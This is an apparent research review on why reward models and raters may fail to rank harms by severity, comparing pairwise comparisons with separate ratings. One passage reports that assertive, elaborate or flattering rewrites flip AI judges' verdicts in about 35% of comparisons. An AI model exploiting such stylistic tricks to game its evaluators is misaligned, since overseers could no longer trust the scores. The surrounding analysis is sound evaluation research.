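The constant cancels, so every probability stays the same and the new scores fit the labels exactly as well as the old ones. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) prove this in *Poolwise*, a paper on comparing scores across prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

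Suppose one user asks for a joke about a colleague. One response declines, and the other makes a mildly insulting joke. Another user has chest pain and asks whether it can wait until morning. One response says to call an ambulance, and the other says to go to bed. If 88% of raters favour the better response to each prompt, the gap between good and bad is 2 points for both. All three sets of scores below fit these labels equally well:

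| Response | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to write the joke | 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Writes the insulting joke | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Says to call an ambulance | 2 | −3 | 2 |
| Says to go to bed | 0 | −5 | 0 |

Most people would consider the advice to go to bed far worse than the joke, because it could kill someone. Only the second set of scores ranks that advice below the joke. But that set also ranks the advice to call an ambulance below the insulting joke, because the constant lowers the scores of both good and bad responses.

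For the reward model to score the two bad responses differently and the good ones equally, the gap must be bigger for the chest pain prompt. The labels support a bigger gap only if more raters agree. If 99% favoured the ambulance, the gap would grow to about 4.6 points. But agreement doesn't measure severity, and raters might agree just as often that declining is less harmful than making the joke, because the comparison is easy. The gap would then be about 4.6 points for both prompts, although one mistake hurts someone's feelings and the other could be fatal. Recording how strongly each rater felt might help to distinguish the two mistakes, if raters used the scale the same way for both prompts.

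The missing constant often does no harm when developers train a language model, because it changes the score of every answer to a prompt equally and training doesn't affect which prompts the model receives. It matters if developers use the scores to select the best responses from many prompts, or block every response below a fixed cutoff. The gaps between scores matter even in ordinary training, because when avoiding one mistake makes another more likely, training tends to favour avoiding the mistake with the larger gap. If the gaps reflect only how often raters agreed, the insult could count for as much as the fatal advice.

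### What a safe or unsafe label adds

A safe or unsafe label can limit the constant. Ji and colleagues use one to train a *cost model*, which is a reward model with the scale reversed, so that higher scores mean more harm. They add this term to the training for each response:

loss = −log σ(s × C)

C is the cost score, and s is +1 if the response is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the scores of harmful responses move above zero and those of harmless responses move below it. Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt now changes the loss, because it can push a harmless response's score above zero or a harmful one's below it.

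When people graded responses for safety, a cost score of zero fell between the highest unsafe grade and the lowest safe grade. This is good evidence that zero has a similar meaning across prompts. But a binary label doesn't determine how far above zero a harmful response should score. If raters label both the insulting joke and the advice to go to bed unsafe, those labels train the cost model only to score both above zero. The three severity levels could distinguish them, but Ji and colleagues use those levels to train a different model, which moderates conversations.

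### What a reward model may learn anyway

The labels don't determine the cancelling constant, but a reward model doesn't necessarily get it wrong. A reward model uses one neural network for every prompt, so it can't simply set each prompt's constant independently. If it learns from many medical prompts to give lower scores to responses that ignore a danger to life, it may do the same on other kinds of prompts.

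Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether scores carry useful information across prompts, using helpfulness instead of harm. They took 378 prompts with four responses each, which people had rated from 0 to 4. They scored all the responses with six existing reward models and kept each model's top 30%, whichever prompts they came from. The kept responses averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for a perfect one.

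Three of the six models had learned from pairwise preferences. To test whether their scores for different prompts were comparable, the researchers had other language models write extra responses to each prompt, and subtracted the average score of those responses from the scores of the original four. This keeps the order of the responses within a prompt but removes much of the difference between prompts. The average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, and by 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three that had learned from pairs. The scores of those three must therefore have contained useful information that the comparisons didn't strictly require them to contain.

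Absolute ratings still helped in another experiment, where the researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they learned each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two model sizes, learning the averages raised the rating of the selected responses by 0.12 points. The model that didn't learn them was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1% correct against 75.3%), so anyone choosing between the two with a standard test based on same-prompt pairs would have picked the worse model for this task.

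These results are encouraging for reward models that learn from comparisons, but they may not carry over to harm. Some prompts are easier to answer well, and a reward model could score well on this test by identifying those prompts. That would not help it rate dangerous medical advice as worse than an insult.

### When the kind of harm drops out

The missing constant resembles a problem in research on punitive damages, where people judged a wrong mainly against others of its kind. Two responses to one prompt often risk the same kind of harm, so comparing them is like comparing two injuries. A rater who sees one response alone may also compare it with others of its kind. If so, single ratings and pairwise comparisons would both miss differences in severity between kinds of harm. This is an inference from experiments on legal cases, and no published study seems to have tested it with AI responses.

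The earlier model of outrage shows how it could happen. Let S be the severity of a response and n the norm for its kind of harm. A rater who judges the response alone reports S − n. A rater who compares two responses with the same kind of harm reports:

(S₁ − n) − (S₂ − n) = S₁ − S₂

The norm cancels in the comparison, just as c(x) does. A single rating still depends on the norm, because the rater has subtracted it from the severity. Suppose the advice to go to bed has a severity of 80 and typical bad medical advice 75, while the joke has a severity of 20 and a typical insult 10. Rated alone, the joke is 10 points worse than its norm and the advice only 5. Absolute ratings would then wrongly rank the joke as worse, and same-prompt comparisons wouldn't rank the two at all.

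A single comparison sometimes covers two kinds of harm, as in the example of the elderly aunt, where one response lied and the other pressured her. Written definitions can also discourage raters from judging each harm by its own standard. *PKU-SafeRLHF* uses the same severity levels for all 19 kinds of harm, so a rater who follows them should rate a mild insult as less severe than a threat to life.

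Other written rules may set a separate standard for each kind of harm. In OpenAI's method, the safety score depends on the specification for the prompt's category, so a 0.5 for privacy means the same as a 0.5 for illicit wrongdoing only if the people who wrote the specifications made them equally strict. Any definite violation can get a 0, whether it reveals a person's address or helps someone build a weapon, so the scores may not show which violation is worse.

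Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), from Johns Hopkins University and Meta, also rank severity within each category in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*. They had an AI model list subtypes of a harm such as violence, rank them by severity, and write stricter and more lenient guidelines. They trained a reward model on safe and unsafe labels and on Bradley-Terry comparisons of the same response under a strict guideline and a lenient one. This teaches the model to respond to a policy's strictness, but the ranking doesn't establish whether the worst privacy violation is worse than the mildest violence.

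Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *SafeAtlas-VL*. They placed images, requests and responses on a single five-level safety scale, then had people pick the riskier item in each pair or call a tie.

| Levels of the two items | Matched the scale's order | Tie | Reversed the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level apart | 61.8% | 22.4% | 15.8% |
| Two or more levels apart | 80.2% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

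People can evidently compare the risks of separate cases, and they usually agree with the scale when the difference is large. But for requests and responses, the levels reflect how far three AI judges agreed that something was unsafe, not how bad it was. An insult that all three judges call unsafe goes into the same top level as instructions for a bomb. The figures also combine all kinds of harm, so they can't show whether people ranked a threat to health above a threat to property.

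Rating every case on one scale wouldn't be enough if raters used it erratically. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analysed two datasets, including *PluriHarms* (2026), in which Americans judged how harmful prompts were. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) found that demographic groups also differ in how much their ratings change with the severity of a violation.

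A direct test could adapt the experiment on punitive damages. Some raters would score the insulting joke or the medical advice alone, and others would score both side by side on the same scale. A control group would do the same with two responses that risk the same kind of harm. If raters judge each response against others of its kind, seeing both should widen the gap between the scores for the joke and the advice more than it widens the gap in the control group.

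### Comparing answers to different prompts

Raters can also compare responses to different prompts, which is called a *cross-prompt comparison*. The two constants then no longer cancel unless they happen to be equal:

(r(x₁, y₁) + c(x₁)) − (r(x₂, y₂) + c(x₂))

A comparison between the joke and the advice to go to bed would therefore help choose among the three sets of scores in the example.

In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare responses to different prompts, using summaries of Reddit posts and an AI assistant's answers to requests for help. People saw two prompts, each with one response, and picked the response that was better for its own prompt or marked the two as equal. In one pair, the assistant suggested bathing a dog that kept scratching, and told a user who wanted a chili recipe that it had no experience of cooking.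 Each response had lost to another answer when people compared answers to the same prompt. When people compared these two, they chose the advice about the dog because it at least answered the question.

Bansal and colleagues collected 2,000 comparisons from people and about 50,000 from ChatGPT, divided between same-prompt and cross-prompt pairs. They report average agreement between people of 68% for different prompts, but their figures for the two datasets average about 65%:

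| Agreement between people | Summaries | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | 69% | 70.1% |
| Different prompts | 62% | 68.8% |

People therefore found it somewhat harder to agree on cross-prompt comparisons, at least for summaries. This is a little surprising. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues mathematically that these comparisons should improve label quality, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which makes the better one easier to identify. But people may find quality harder to compare when the tasks differ.

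The new comparisons added information to the earlier ones. When both responses had won their earlier comparisons, or both had lost, annotators preferred one of them 71% of the time and called the rest ties. When one had won and the other had lost, annotators preferred the earlier loser in 19% of cases and called the two equal in another 28%, so winning a same-prompt comparison may only mean that the other response to that prompt was worse.

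Bansal and colleagues then trained a language model on these labels. The usual method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the language model to favour the preferred response to a prompt without training a separate reward model. Their version also uses cross-prompt comparisons, by making the preferred prompt and response together more likely relative to the rejected ones. ChatGPT preferred their model's answers to reference answers more often than it did the usual method's, by 5.2 percentage points on summaries and 3.3 on helpful answers.

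Their version had about twice as many comparisons to learn from. The gain on summaries was still 4.2 points when the total number of comparisons was held constant and half of them were across prompts, so extra data can't explain most of the gain. But ChatGPT both labeled the training data and judged the results, so part of the gain may reflect ChatGPT's particular preferences.

The experiment shows that cross-prompt comparisons are practical for helpfulness. Harmlessness would need a different question, because asking which response is better *for its own prompt* invites raters to judge each response against others to similar prompts. A fairly good answer to a dangerous request might then be preferred to a poor answer to a harmless one. To learn about severity, developers would have to ask which response would do more harm.

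Bansal and colleagues expect some pairs of answers to be hard to compare, such as one about cooking fried rice and one about stealing a neighbour's wifi. They suggest that developers might choose pairs with similar prompts. For harmlessness, that could make the labels more reliable, but it would leave out many comparisons between different kinds of harm, which same-prompt labels rarely provide.

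## Do the same raters apply different standards in comparisons and in ratings

If raters applied one standard throughout, their ratings and their comparisons would rank the same responses in the same order. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this by collecting both kinds of label for the same pairs of responses, from people and from GPT-3.5. They told raters to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness together, so the labels measure general quality, of which harmlessness is only one part.

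### Scores turned into verdicts

The responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small language model answering everyday instructions. Some raters scored one response at a time from 1 to 7. Others saw two responses and picked the better one or called them equal. Bansal and colleagues turned the scores into comparisons, so that a response with a 5 beat one with a 4, and two responses with 5s tied.

| Verdict from ratings against verdict from comparison | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
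|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two formats gave different results on about 59% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5. They matched on the other 41% and 42%, only slightly more than the 33% and 38% or so expected by chance from unrelated labels with the same shares of ties and wins. Most of the mismatches involved a tie, but when both formats produced a winner, they produced opposite winners about 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5.

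On the comparison screen, the tie option was marked "Use Sparingly", while nothing discouraged people from giving two responses the same score in the ratings. Bansal and colleagues also combined three people's answers for each item. In a related check, they rounded the average of three scores to a whole number. If they did the same here, averages of 4.67 and 5.33 would both have become 5 and counted as a tie.

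GPT-3.5 could not report a tie in comparisons because its prompt allowed only two answers. Bansal and colleagues asked it about each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if its choice changed. This happened for 47% of pairs. These ties show that response order affected the model's choice, which is a kind of noise. They are little evidence of whether it would have rated the responses equally.

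The human ratings and comparisons also came from different people, 13 workers for each task, so no one's ratings can be checked against their own comparisons. Only GPT-3.5 did both tasks.

To find out why ratings and comparisons disagreed, Bansal and colleagues asked some raters to explain their answers. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words using the word "peeling". One response was short, the other was a rambling story about two people and an orange, and neither followed the instruction. People who saw one response gave the short one an average score of about 4 and the story about 2, mostly citing the rules each had broken. Two of the three people who saw both preferred the story, and one of them called the short response boring in comparison. When both responses break the rules, raters may compare them on something else. This is one example, though, and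 it is hard to reconcile with the claim in the abstract that people gave denser responses higher ratings but cared more about accuracy in comparisons. Here the denser response did worse in ratings and better in the comparison.

### The same scale with both responses in view

The main test changed both the evaluation mode and the response scale, so it can't show which one caused the disagreement. In an appendix, Bansal and colleagues describe a test that held the scale constant. Raters saw two responses together and scored each from 1 to 7. In 58% of 500 comparisons, these scores led to a different verdict than scores given to each response on its own.

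This is the most direct evidence on whether evaluation mode alone changes the labels AI developers collect. Disagreement was about as common when only the mode changed as when the scale changed too, which suggests that the switch from scores to choices was not the main cause. Bansal and colleagues conclude that raters attend to different qualities in the two modes.

The conclusion needs a baseline that they didn't collect. Someone who scores the same responses again a week later, in the same mode, will give some different scores. The appendix doesn't report how often this happens, whether people or GPT-3.5 gave the side-by-side scores, or how many of the disagreements involved ties.

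A little algebra shows what the baseline should be. Suppose raters score a pair twice, and let D be the probability that the two rounds give different verdicts. The subscripts show whether each round was separate (S) or joint (J). Let p_k be the probability of verdict k in separate evaluation, where k is "first better", "second better" or "equal", and let q_k be the same probability in joint evaluation. If the rounds are independent, then

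D_SJ − (D_SS + D_JJ) / 2 = ½ × Σ (p_k − q_k)²

The right-hand side is zero only if the mode doesn't affect the verdicts. So the disagreement that needs explaining is D_SJ minus the average of the two retest rates. Bansal and colleagues measured D_SJ but not the retest rates.

The excess can be small even when the mode has a large effect. In separate evaluation, a rater might favour the first response 60% of the time, favour the second 30% of the time, and rate them equally 10% of the time. In joint evaluation, the same rater might favour the first 30% of the time and the second 60%, with ties still at 10%. This rater would disagree with themselves in 54% of retests within either mode and in 63% of tests across modes. The mode would add only 9 percentage points of disagreement, even though it reversed the rater's usual verdict. The appendix result would also be entirely noise if two rounds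 of single scores would have disagreed on 58% of pairs, and two rounds of joint scores would have too.

Other figures in the paper suggest that the scores were noisy. One person's score differed from the average of three other people's by 1.08 points, which is large compared with the average gap between two responses. That gap was 1.58 points when both formats picked the same winner and 1.28 points when they picked opposite winners. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) similarly argues that AI judges' inconsistency and disagreement with people both depend on how close the two responses are. Noise would produce this pattern, but so would a slight change of standard, since the results for close pairs are the easiest to reverse.

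### How often raters disagree with themselves

Other studies have measured retest noise, though not for harm. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. The experts first scored the paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique. After two days' rest, they compared pairs of the same paintings. When a pair was repeated, individual experts gave the same verdict between 78% and 93% of the time. If the raters in the appendix test were as consistent, noise could not explain most of the 58%. But these figures come from specialists comparing paintings, and scores given one at a time may be noisier.

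The experts agreed with one another more when they compared. All five gave the same verdict on 42% of pairs in direct comparison, but on only 29% when Zhao and colleagues worked out the verdicts from the ratings. This shows that comparison made the experts' answers more alike, which could happen because it reduced noise or because it drew everyone's attention to the same features. The published results don't include the most relevant figure, how often an expert's comparison contradicted that expert's own ratings. Separate evaluation was also less separate than usual, because the experts could look at reference paintings for each score while they rated. (Zhao and colleagues describe the labels in *Peering Through Preferences* as coming from the same annotators in both formats, but that study's appendix reports two groups.)

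AI judges, which are language models that assess other models' responses, are noisy too. For *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. If there are only two possible verdicts, two randomly chosen runs could disagree up to about 23% of the time. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that scores also vary, with at least one in five scores from AI judges differing from the judge's most frequent score for the same response.

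In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that an AI judge's scores conflicted with its own comparisons in 23.3% of pairs, counting a tie in one format and a winner in the other as a conflict. Rerun noise alone could produce at least that many conflicts in Yagubyan's judges, although those were different models doing different tasks. Wang and colleagues reduced the conflicts to 14.9%, mainly by having the judge score on a finer scale and averaging over the scores it might have given. So some of the original conflicts arose because the coarse scale gave the same score to responses of different quality.

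### When each format favours its own product

Bansal and colleagues provide better evidence of a change in standards. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, excluding ties. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Judges then either compared that answer with one from an older OpenAI model or rated the two separately. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the win rate of a randomly chosen Alpaca answer.

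| How people judged the answers | Reward model that learned from ratings | Reward model that learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By rating | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Someone who evaluated the two models by comparison would conclude that comparisons produce much better training data, while someone who used ratings would see almost no difference. In a further test with a different type of reward model and GPT-3.5 as the judge, each model had a clearly higher win rate than the other when answers were judged in the format it was trained on. Under comparison, the answers chosen by the comparison-trained model won 47.3% of the time, against 43.9% for the rating-trained model's. Under rating, they won 42.0% of the time, against 47.7%.

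Random noise in the labels could make either reward model worse, but it doesn't explain why each did better under its own format. The labels must have differed in some systematic way that the reward models learned. The training method can't explain the pattern either, because it remained when Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings to pairwise labels and trained both models by the same method.

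The human evidence is less certain. Each win rate has a standard error of up to about 2 points, so the 0.7-point difference under rating could easily be chance. Evaluation mode and response scale changed together in all of these tests, so the systematic difference could come from either. The reward models were trained on GPT-3.5's labels, so their results are mainly evidence about GPT-3.5's standards.

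### What distracts an AI judge

One possible reason for the systematic difference is that comparisons draw attention to features that shouldn't matter. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* tests this with four open models as judges. For each pair of answers to a general question, the researchers had another model rewrite the judge's less preferred answer in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style, instructing it not to change the facts. Then they had the judge evaluate the answers again.

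| Style of the rewritten answer | Verdict flipped in comparisons | Verdict flipped in absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Elaborate | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Random variation between runs probably explains little of this, because the researchers used the judge's probability for each possible answer instead of sampling one answer. They didn't include a neutral rewrite, though, so some answers may have flipped because the new version was clearer.

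Absolute scores may also look stable because they reflect few differences between answers. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* also tested pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. The equal scores were correct, because the judges were asked to assess only formatting. When one answer broke one or two instructions but sounded assertive, judges became much less likely to recognise the better answer by comparing, but hardly less likely by scoring.

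An earlier study, *The Comparative Trap* (2024), similarly argues that comparison amplifies the biases of AI judges. But scoring responses separately can miss real differences. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an AI judge gave two responses to the same prompt identical scores 67% of the time. When the researchers had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly, it nearly always picked a winner, and it identified the better response substantially more often than it did with separate scores. Comparison is therefore more sensitive to small differences, whether or not they are relevant. Evaluability would predict this for people, but an AI judge might behave the same way for other reasons, such as having learned from human comparisons.

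These studies all concern formatting or general quality. None of them tests whether raters make the equivalent mistake in harmlessness comparisons, which would be to prefer the more apologetic of two equally dangerous answers.

### Reversals in the moral judgments of AI models

The closest test of AI models' moral judgments is *From Stability to Inconsistency* (Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues, 2025). It uses 1,079 dilemmas written with the help of a language model. Each has six possible actions, one for each of these values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, liberty and sanctity. In one dilemma, a manager discovers a security flaw that exposes customers' data. The fairness option is to report it publicly and compensate users, and the sanctity option is to halt all other projects and cleanse the software. The models said whether they would take an action presented alone, and also chose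 among two, three or all six actions.

| Model | Accepted the sanctity action alone | Accepted the fairness action alone | Chose fairness over sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 79% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 68% | 62% |
| Claude-3 | 37% | 48% | 65% |
| Claude-3.5 | 70% | 71% | 72% |

The two GPT models accepted sanctity more often than fairness when they saw one action, but favoured fairness when they saw both. Of the six values, fairness ranked fifth by how often GPT-4o accepted it alone and second by its record in pairs. The Claude models showed no such reversal.

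This apparent joint-separate reversal could occur even if a model values the actions the same way in both modes. Suppose a model accepts any action it values above 5 out of 10. It values the sanctity action at 6 in every dilemma, and the fairness action at 9 in 62% of dilemmas and 4 in the rest. It will then accept the sanctity action every time and the fairness action only 62% of the time, but it will choose fairness in 62% of the pairs. This is because the yes-or-no question measures how often an action passes the threshold, while the choice measures how often it is valued above the other action. To find out whether a model's standard changed, Jotautaitė and colleagues would have had to use one scale in both modes and compare answers dilemma by dilemma. All four models are also old by now.

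Other work on AI models covers parts of the design. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) has models choose the morally worse of two situations, but never has them judge one alone. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varies the response scale by presenting the same dilemmas with number scales, open questions and choices. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) first measures how often a model's verdict changes when the same case is repeated unchanged, then tests the effect of changing the story or the question. A study of evaluation mode would also need to measure that baseline first.

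### The gap in the evidence on harm

There seems to be no published study in which the same people compared AI responses for harm and also rated each one alone. The table sorts the studies by what changes between the two sets of judgments.

| What changes | General quality, paintings or moral dilemmas | Harmlessness of AI responses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a retest) | Zhao and colleagues (people), Yagubyan (AI) | Empty |
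| Mode only | Bansal and colleagues, side-by-side scores | Empty |
| Scale only | *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (AI) | Partly filled by the clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer* |
| Mode and scale | Bansal and colleagues (people and AI), Zhao and colleagues (people), *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Wang and colleagues and Jotautaitė and colleagues (AI) | Empty |

The clinicians chose the answer that was better overall, not the less harmful one, so a mismatch between their choices and their harmlessness ratings doesn't show that they judged harm inconsistently.

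Separate and joint evaluation are each common on their own. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) collected more than 82,000 ratings of how harmful single responses were, on a five-point scale, from 17 people in one phase and 12 in another. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), four annotators saw several responses to the same prompt in one item and scored their safety. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) uses MultiPref, a dataset in which four evaluators compare each pair on harmlessness separately from helpfulness and truthfulness. But these projects used different people, responses and questions, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of evaluation mode.

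Existing data might allow a rough test. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, researchers could count how often the response with the higher severity level won the harmlessness comparison. AI models did some of the labelling, though, and with only three severity levels, many pairs would tie.

Ethical concerns may be one reason for the gap. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had one pool of workers in India both compare and score responses in ten languages, for about 90,000 judgments. For ethical reasons, they used an AI judge instead of the workers for the safety evaluation, and it only scored responses one at a time.

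### An experiment with both modes and both scales

Landy and colleagues have already had the same people judge killings both side by side and one at a time, and a similar study could use AI responses. It would need to use mild harms to avoid distressing the raters. For example, a landlord might ask an AI model for help getting a tenant to leave. One response drafts a notice with a false deadline, which would cost the tenant about $300 in rushed moving expenses. Another response instead recommends an agency whose false notices typically cost tenants $900. A short note beside each response would state the likely cost. The second response does more harm than the first, but indirectly, through the agency.

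The study would need three kinds of pair:

- In conflict pairs, the direct response does less harm, as in the landlord's case.
- In directness pairs, both responses cost the tenant the same, but one acts through the agency.
- In harm pairs, both responses are direct, but one costs the tenant more.

If raters judge AI responses as they judge drug companies, they will score the false notice as more harmful when they see one response at a time, and the referral as more harmful when they see both together. The other pairs would show why the order reverses. If the gap in the directness pairs is smaller in joint evaluation, raters are less lenient towards indirect harm when they compare responses. If the gap in the harm pairs is larger, they give more weight to the amount of harm.

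Crossing modes with scales raises a small problem, because nobody can pick the more harmful of one response. A yes-or-no question about whether the response is too harmful to send works in either mode, and can stand in for a choice in separate evaluation:

| Question | One response in view | Two responses in view |
|---|---|---|
| How harmful is it, from 1 to 7? | Yes | Yes, for each response |
| Is it too harmful to send? | Yes | Yes, for each response |
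| Which is more harmful, or are they equal? | Not possible | Yes |

Each rater would judge every pair twice, at least two weeks apart. For each pair, raters would be randomly assigned one of the five tasks in each session, sometimes the same task both times. Those repeats would supply the retest rates missing from the appendix test by Bansal and colleagues. Ignoring order, the five tasks form 15 combinations of two, including the five repeats. With 60 pairs, each rater would do each combination four times, so 200 raters would provide 800 double judgments for each. The standard error of each disagreement rate would be about 2 points, or somewhat more because one rater's answers resemble one another. An excess of 9 points, as in the earlier example, should be easy to detect.

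When raters see one response at a time, the two responses in a pair should be separated by many others. Raters may still remember the first when they reach the second. The researchers could check for this by analysing only the response from each pair that a rater saw first in the first session, which is as close to pure separate evaluation as the design allows.

An overall excess would show that the mode affects the answers, but it could arise because raters are more decisive when they compare. A change of standard would require the ratings to shift in a consistent direction, with the referral rated more harmful relative to the false notice. Comparing the two sets of 1-to-7 scores would measure the effect of mode, and comparing the scores with the choices for pairs shown together would measure the effect of scale. If only the choices differed, developers could keep showing responses in pairs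 and ask for scores. If the scores shifted between modes, developers would have to decide which mode's standard they wanted.

They would also need to be careful about mixing the two kinds of label. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) proposes a method that uses ratings to estimate roughly how good each candidate is and comparisons to put the best ones in order. The method assumes that each candidate has one underlying quality, which both kinds of label reflect. The paper's simulations build in this assumption, so they can't test it. If raters condemn the false notice in one mode and the referral in the other, the method would estimate a single quality from two standards, and the result would depend on how many labels of each kind it had used.

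The same experiment would be cheap to run on AI judges, which already make many harmlessness comparisons in place of people. A judge carries no memory from one fresh query to the next, so seeing one case could not affect its rating of another. Researchers could also repeat every question 50 times to measure the noise. The results would apply only to those judges, and researchers would still have to test people to learn whether their standards change in the same way.
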